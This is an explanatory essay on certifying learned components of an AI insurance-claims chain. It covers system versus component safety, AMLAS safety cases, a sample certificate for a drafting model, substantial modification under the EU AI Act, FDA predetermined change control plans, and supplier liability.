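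Testing cannot establish that the chain will stay safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives several reasons, mostly from work on vehicles and robots. A safety analysis depends on correct and complete knowledge of the system. For a learned component, the data specify what counts as correct behaviour, and no data set covers every possible input. Formal proofs don't scale to large neural networks, so engineers must rely on testing. A system in the open world will also meet things its designers never saw, and methods for detecting novelty are imperfect.

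For example, the claims assistant might treat its first claim for a home battery fire as an ordinary electrical fault. The developer can't promise that this will never happen, but it can promise to run the probe set every week and to stop the assistant within a day of a serious failure.

### The dispute over certifying a part alone

Engineers disagree about whether anyone can certify a part without the system around it. Those who think it's possible can point to the car industry, where suppliers approve safety elements out of context under written assumptions that each carmaker checks later. Without a similar arrangement, Firm C would have to repeat its whole analysis for every customer, and small customers would probably get none. Some faults are also defects in any setting, such as a privacy filter letting through account numbers it should block.

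Leveson's work on system safety takes the opposing view that safety results from how parts interact and how people use them, so a part on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. The lost exclusion clause supports this view, since every part had met its specification.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by considering misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, they point out that a phishing email can be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model never receives. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They think the argument also applies to many accidents, though less strongly. It fits the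 drafting model well, because the model cannot detect a policy exclusion if the clause is missing from its input.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to blanket statements on either side. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its use, and that deciding which takes skill. This is a fair point about where to fix safety problems, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that work on models is useful. But it doesn't follow that anyone can declare a model safe without knowing what it is for.

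A harder problem with certifying parts is that a list of assumptions contains only what somebody thought of. Neither Firm B nor the developer had written down how many words the drafting model could accept. Defenders can answer that an analysis of the whole system may also omit things, and that a written list at least gives the integrator something to compare with the real system. Much of the disagreement disappears if the developer certifies that the drafting model "meets its contract" rather than that it is "safe". The two sides can still disagree about whether the contract sets the right requirements, which only an analysis of the whole chain can settle.

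### How AMLAS connects a part to its system

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS; Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that produces a safety case for a single learned component but starts from the safety requirements of the whole system. Engineers work out which of those requirements the component must meet, then collect evidence about its detailed requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

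The top claim in the component's safety case is that, in a defined environment, the component satisfies the system safety requirements allocated to it. The developer also states the assumption that the engineers responsible for the system identified those requirements correctly. Evidence for that assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole system, so a component's safety case is incomplete without a system safety case.

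The guidance gives the example of models that predict which COVID-19 patients in intensive care will die. Their predictions are highly sensitive to a hospital's admission rules, which vary with demand and capacity. A shortage of beds could therefore make such a model less accurate even if the model itself did not change. Similarly, if the insurer began to settle simple claims by telephone, the drafting model would receive mostly difficult ones and its success rate would probably fall.

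AMLAS also lets engineers relax the requirements on a component that has a backup. The insurer's employee could be the backup for the drafting model, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that people tend to trust automated output too readily. The developer should measure how many wrong drafts the employee catches before relaxing any requirement.

The guidance mainly addresses models that engineers train once on labelled examples, and applying it requires information about the data and training. The developer may have that information for its own drafting model, but Firm A is unlikely to supply it for a hosted model.

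### A sample certificate for the drafting model

The certificate below covers conformance and one kind of fault tolerance. The details are illustrative.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the assumptions hold, the drafting model reaches the decision that experienced claims handlers would reach on at least 89% of home insurance claims. If the clauses arrive in a different order, it reaches the same decision at least 95% of the time. |
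| Evidence | 460 correct decisions on 500 past claims, and 196 unchanged decisions on 200 claims with shuffled clauses. The developer ran both tests between 9 and 20 November 2026. Both rates are lower bounds with 95% confidence. |
| Assumptions | The clauses include the one that decides the claim. They come from the customer's own policy, in the version that applied on the date of the damage. They total no more than 2,400 words. An employee who can open the full policy reads every draft before the insurer acts on it. |
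| Not covered | Missing clauses (61% of tests passed), contradictory clauses (48%), planted instructions, and the performance of Firms A, B and C. |
| Versions | Drafting model 2.3, prompt 14, input cap of 3,000 words, test set 6. |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or the day the insurer's next policy wording takes effect, if that is earlier. |
| Events that void it | The developer changes the model, prompt or cap. The insurer uses the model for another kind of insurance, or tells employees to approve drafts unread. A review finds that the test answers were wrong often enough to bring either rate below the one claimed. |

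Firm A can replace its query-writing model without voiding this certificate, because it covers only what the drafting model does with suitable clauses. A certificate for the whole chain would lapse as soon as the firm replaced that model.

A change at Firm A or Firm B can still affect the drafting model's certificate indirectly. If a new search service finds clauses in long policies that the old one missed, more of the difficult claims will meet the assumptions, and the success rate on suitable inputs may fall below 89%. After any confirmed change upstream, the developer should suspend the certificate until it has run the drafting model on a fresh sample of claims.

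### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

An assistant for home insurance claims is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so this certificate would be a private matter between the developer and the insurer. Adapting the chain to price health insurance would require a conformity assessment, which establishes that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers carry out this assessment themselves, without an outside body, for most of the listed high-risk uses, including insurance pricing.

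A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The duty applies even if the existing customer is the only user. A comparison with Holistic AI's copy of *Article 43* confirms that the Digital Omnibus left this rule unchanged when it amended other parts of the article in July 2026.

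The European Commission's *Recital 128* is worded more broadly, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Recitals help lawyers interpret the articles but create no duties of their own. A cautious developer would still test after any change that might affect compliance.

Schnurr's examples show how hard it is to tell when a change counts as a substantial modification. A retailer buys a tool that ranks job applicants. It then uses the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds an analysis of video recordings. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether retraining the model on the past year's applications, or lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings, would count.

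A supplier's update can also count. In another version of the example, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool, and the accuracy of the tool's predictions changes significantly. Schnurr says it depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update. By that test, the developer could have to reassess its pricing tool because of Firm A's new model, even though it had changed nothing itself.

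It is also uncertain who would have to do the reassessment. Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Read literally, this might make Firm A the provider of a pricing tool it does not know about. Schnurr notes that when several AI systems depend on one another, the Act does not make clear where the modification took place or who is responsible for it.

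Until the Commission answers such questions, existing EU guidance on product rules offers a rough test. A change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, either creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and calls for new protective measures. The guidance also says that a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect, which gives the developer another reason to keep separate results for each component.

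*Article 96* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) reported in January that guidance on various practical issues would follow during the year, but the guidelines on substantial modification do not appear to be out as of early December. Draft guidelines from May discuss systems whose components jointly influence a decision, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but they concern which systems are high-risk, not what happens after a change. The developer has some time, since the duties for insurance pricing begin only on 2 December 2027.

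### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers seek approval for future changes along with the device. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in final form on 18 August 2025. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, such a plan has three parts: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

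Once the FDA has authorised a device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that its guidance documents create no legally enforceable duties.

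The developer of the claims assistant could attach a similar plan to a certificate for the whole chain:

- **Change:** Firm A replaces its query-writing model with a newer version, and nothing else in the chain changes.
- **Method:** The developer runs both versions on 1,000 past claims, with live searches at Firm B. It accepts the new version if the lower bound on the chain's success rate stays above 90% and no confirmed negative flip would pay an excluded claim.
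- **Impact:** Worse queries could cause missing clauses and wrong drafts, or send more claims to the employee.

The certificate would then stay in force if the new model passed. In the EU, such a plan would also help show that the provider had foreseen the change. Article 43 explicitly exempts only planned changes to systems that continue to learn after release, so for a one-off replacement the developer would have to rely on the general definition.

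A plan works only if the developer learns of the change in time to run the tests, so it cannot cover an unannounced change. A plan that approved "any model Firm A chooses" would not specify any change.

An approved change to one component can also harm another. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward, with looser thresholds for low-risk patients. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer data, as its change control plan allows, and the estimates for elderly patients become more accurate. But the ward system's vendor validated the thresholds against the old estimates. If many of these estimates fall, the alarms for those patients become less sensitive, and nurses may take longer to notice that a patient is deteriorating. Probably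 neither vendor has made a substantial modification. A change control plan should therefore assess the impact on every component that uses the changed system's output.

Small changes can add up too. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic review of whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, while acknowledging that this would add work. The expiry date on the sample certificate serves the same purpose.

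### Who answers for a supplier's part

A developer that sells the health pricing tool under its own name is the provider and answers to regulators for the whole system, including the queries from Firm A and the search results from Firm B. Article 25 requires the suppliers to help, but that does not make them providers of the tool.

According to the AI Act Service Desk, a firm that puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market becomes the system's provider, although the parties can allocate the obligations differently by contract. If the insurer offered the pricing tool to other insurers under its own brand, it would replace the developer as provider, and the developer would have to cooperate with it. When a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a lift, has a high-risk AI safety component, the product's manufacturer is the component's provider if it sells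 the two together under its own name.

These rules determine who must satisfy the regulator, but who compensates a customer for a wrong decision depends on contracts and liability law. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like to think of safety as a property of models partly because it would make liability simple. Under that view, a company would pay if and only if its model broke a safety guarantee. In a chain, the developer could negotiate a contract term making Firm B pay for losses caused by missing clauses. That would protect the developer's finances but would not show how often clauses go missing.

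### When a supplier refuses to provide evidence

Suppose Firm B will not identify the version of its index, say when it rebuilds the index, or allow test searches before a release. The developer has four options.

The developer could restrict the assistant to customers whose policies are short enough for the drafting model to read in full, which would remove the need for Firm B's search. But customers with long policies, who may most need a careful reading, could not use the assistant.

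The developer can add a check. Its software can compare the date on each clause with the insurer's register of current policies, and an employee can read the list of exclusions before approving any payment above, say, $5,000. A check works when someone can detect the fault in time. It would not help if Firm B refused to say how it protects customers' messages, because the developer would learn of a leak only after it had happened.

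The developer could **replace the part** with another search service, if one will accept the contract, or with its own index of the insurer's documents, which it would then have to maintain. Either choice means testing the whole chain again. For a high-risk system, replacement may be the only way to keep the product on the market, since Article 25 requires a written agreement with each supplier it covers and the developer can't make one without the supplier's consent.

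The developer can certify the drafting model, because the evidence for that comes from stored clauses and does not depend on Firm B's cooperation. It should refuse to certify the chain, and should give the insurer a list of the questions Firm B would not answer. The insurer may have more influence over Firm B than the developer does, particularly if the search service holds the insurer's own policy documents.
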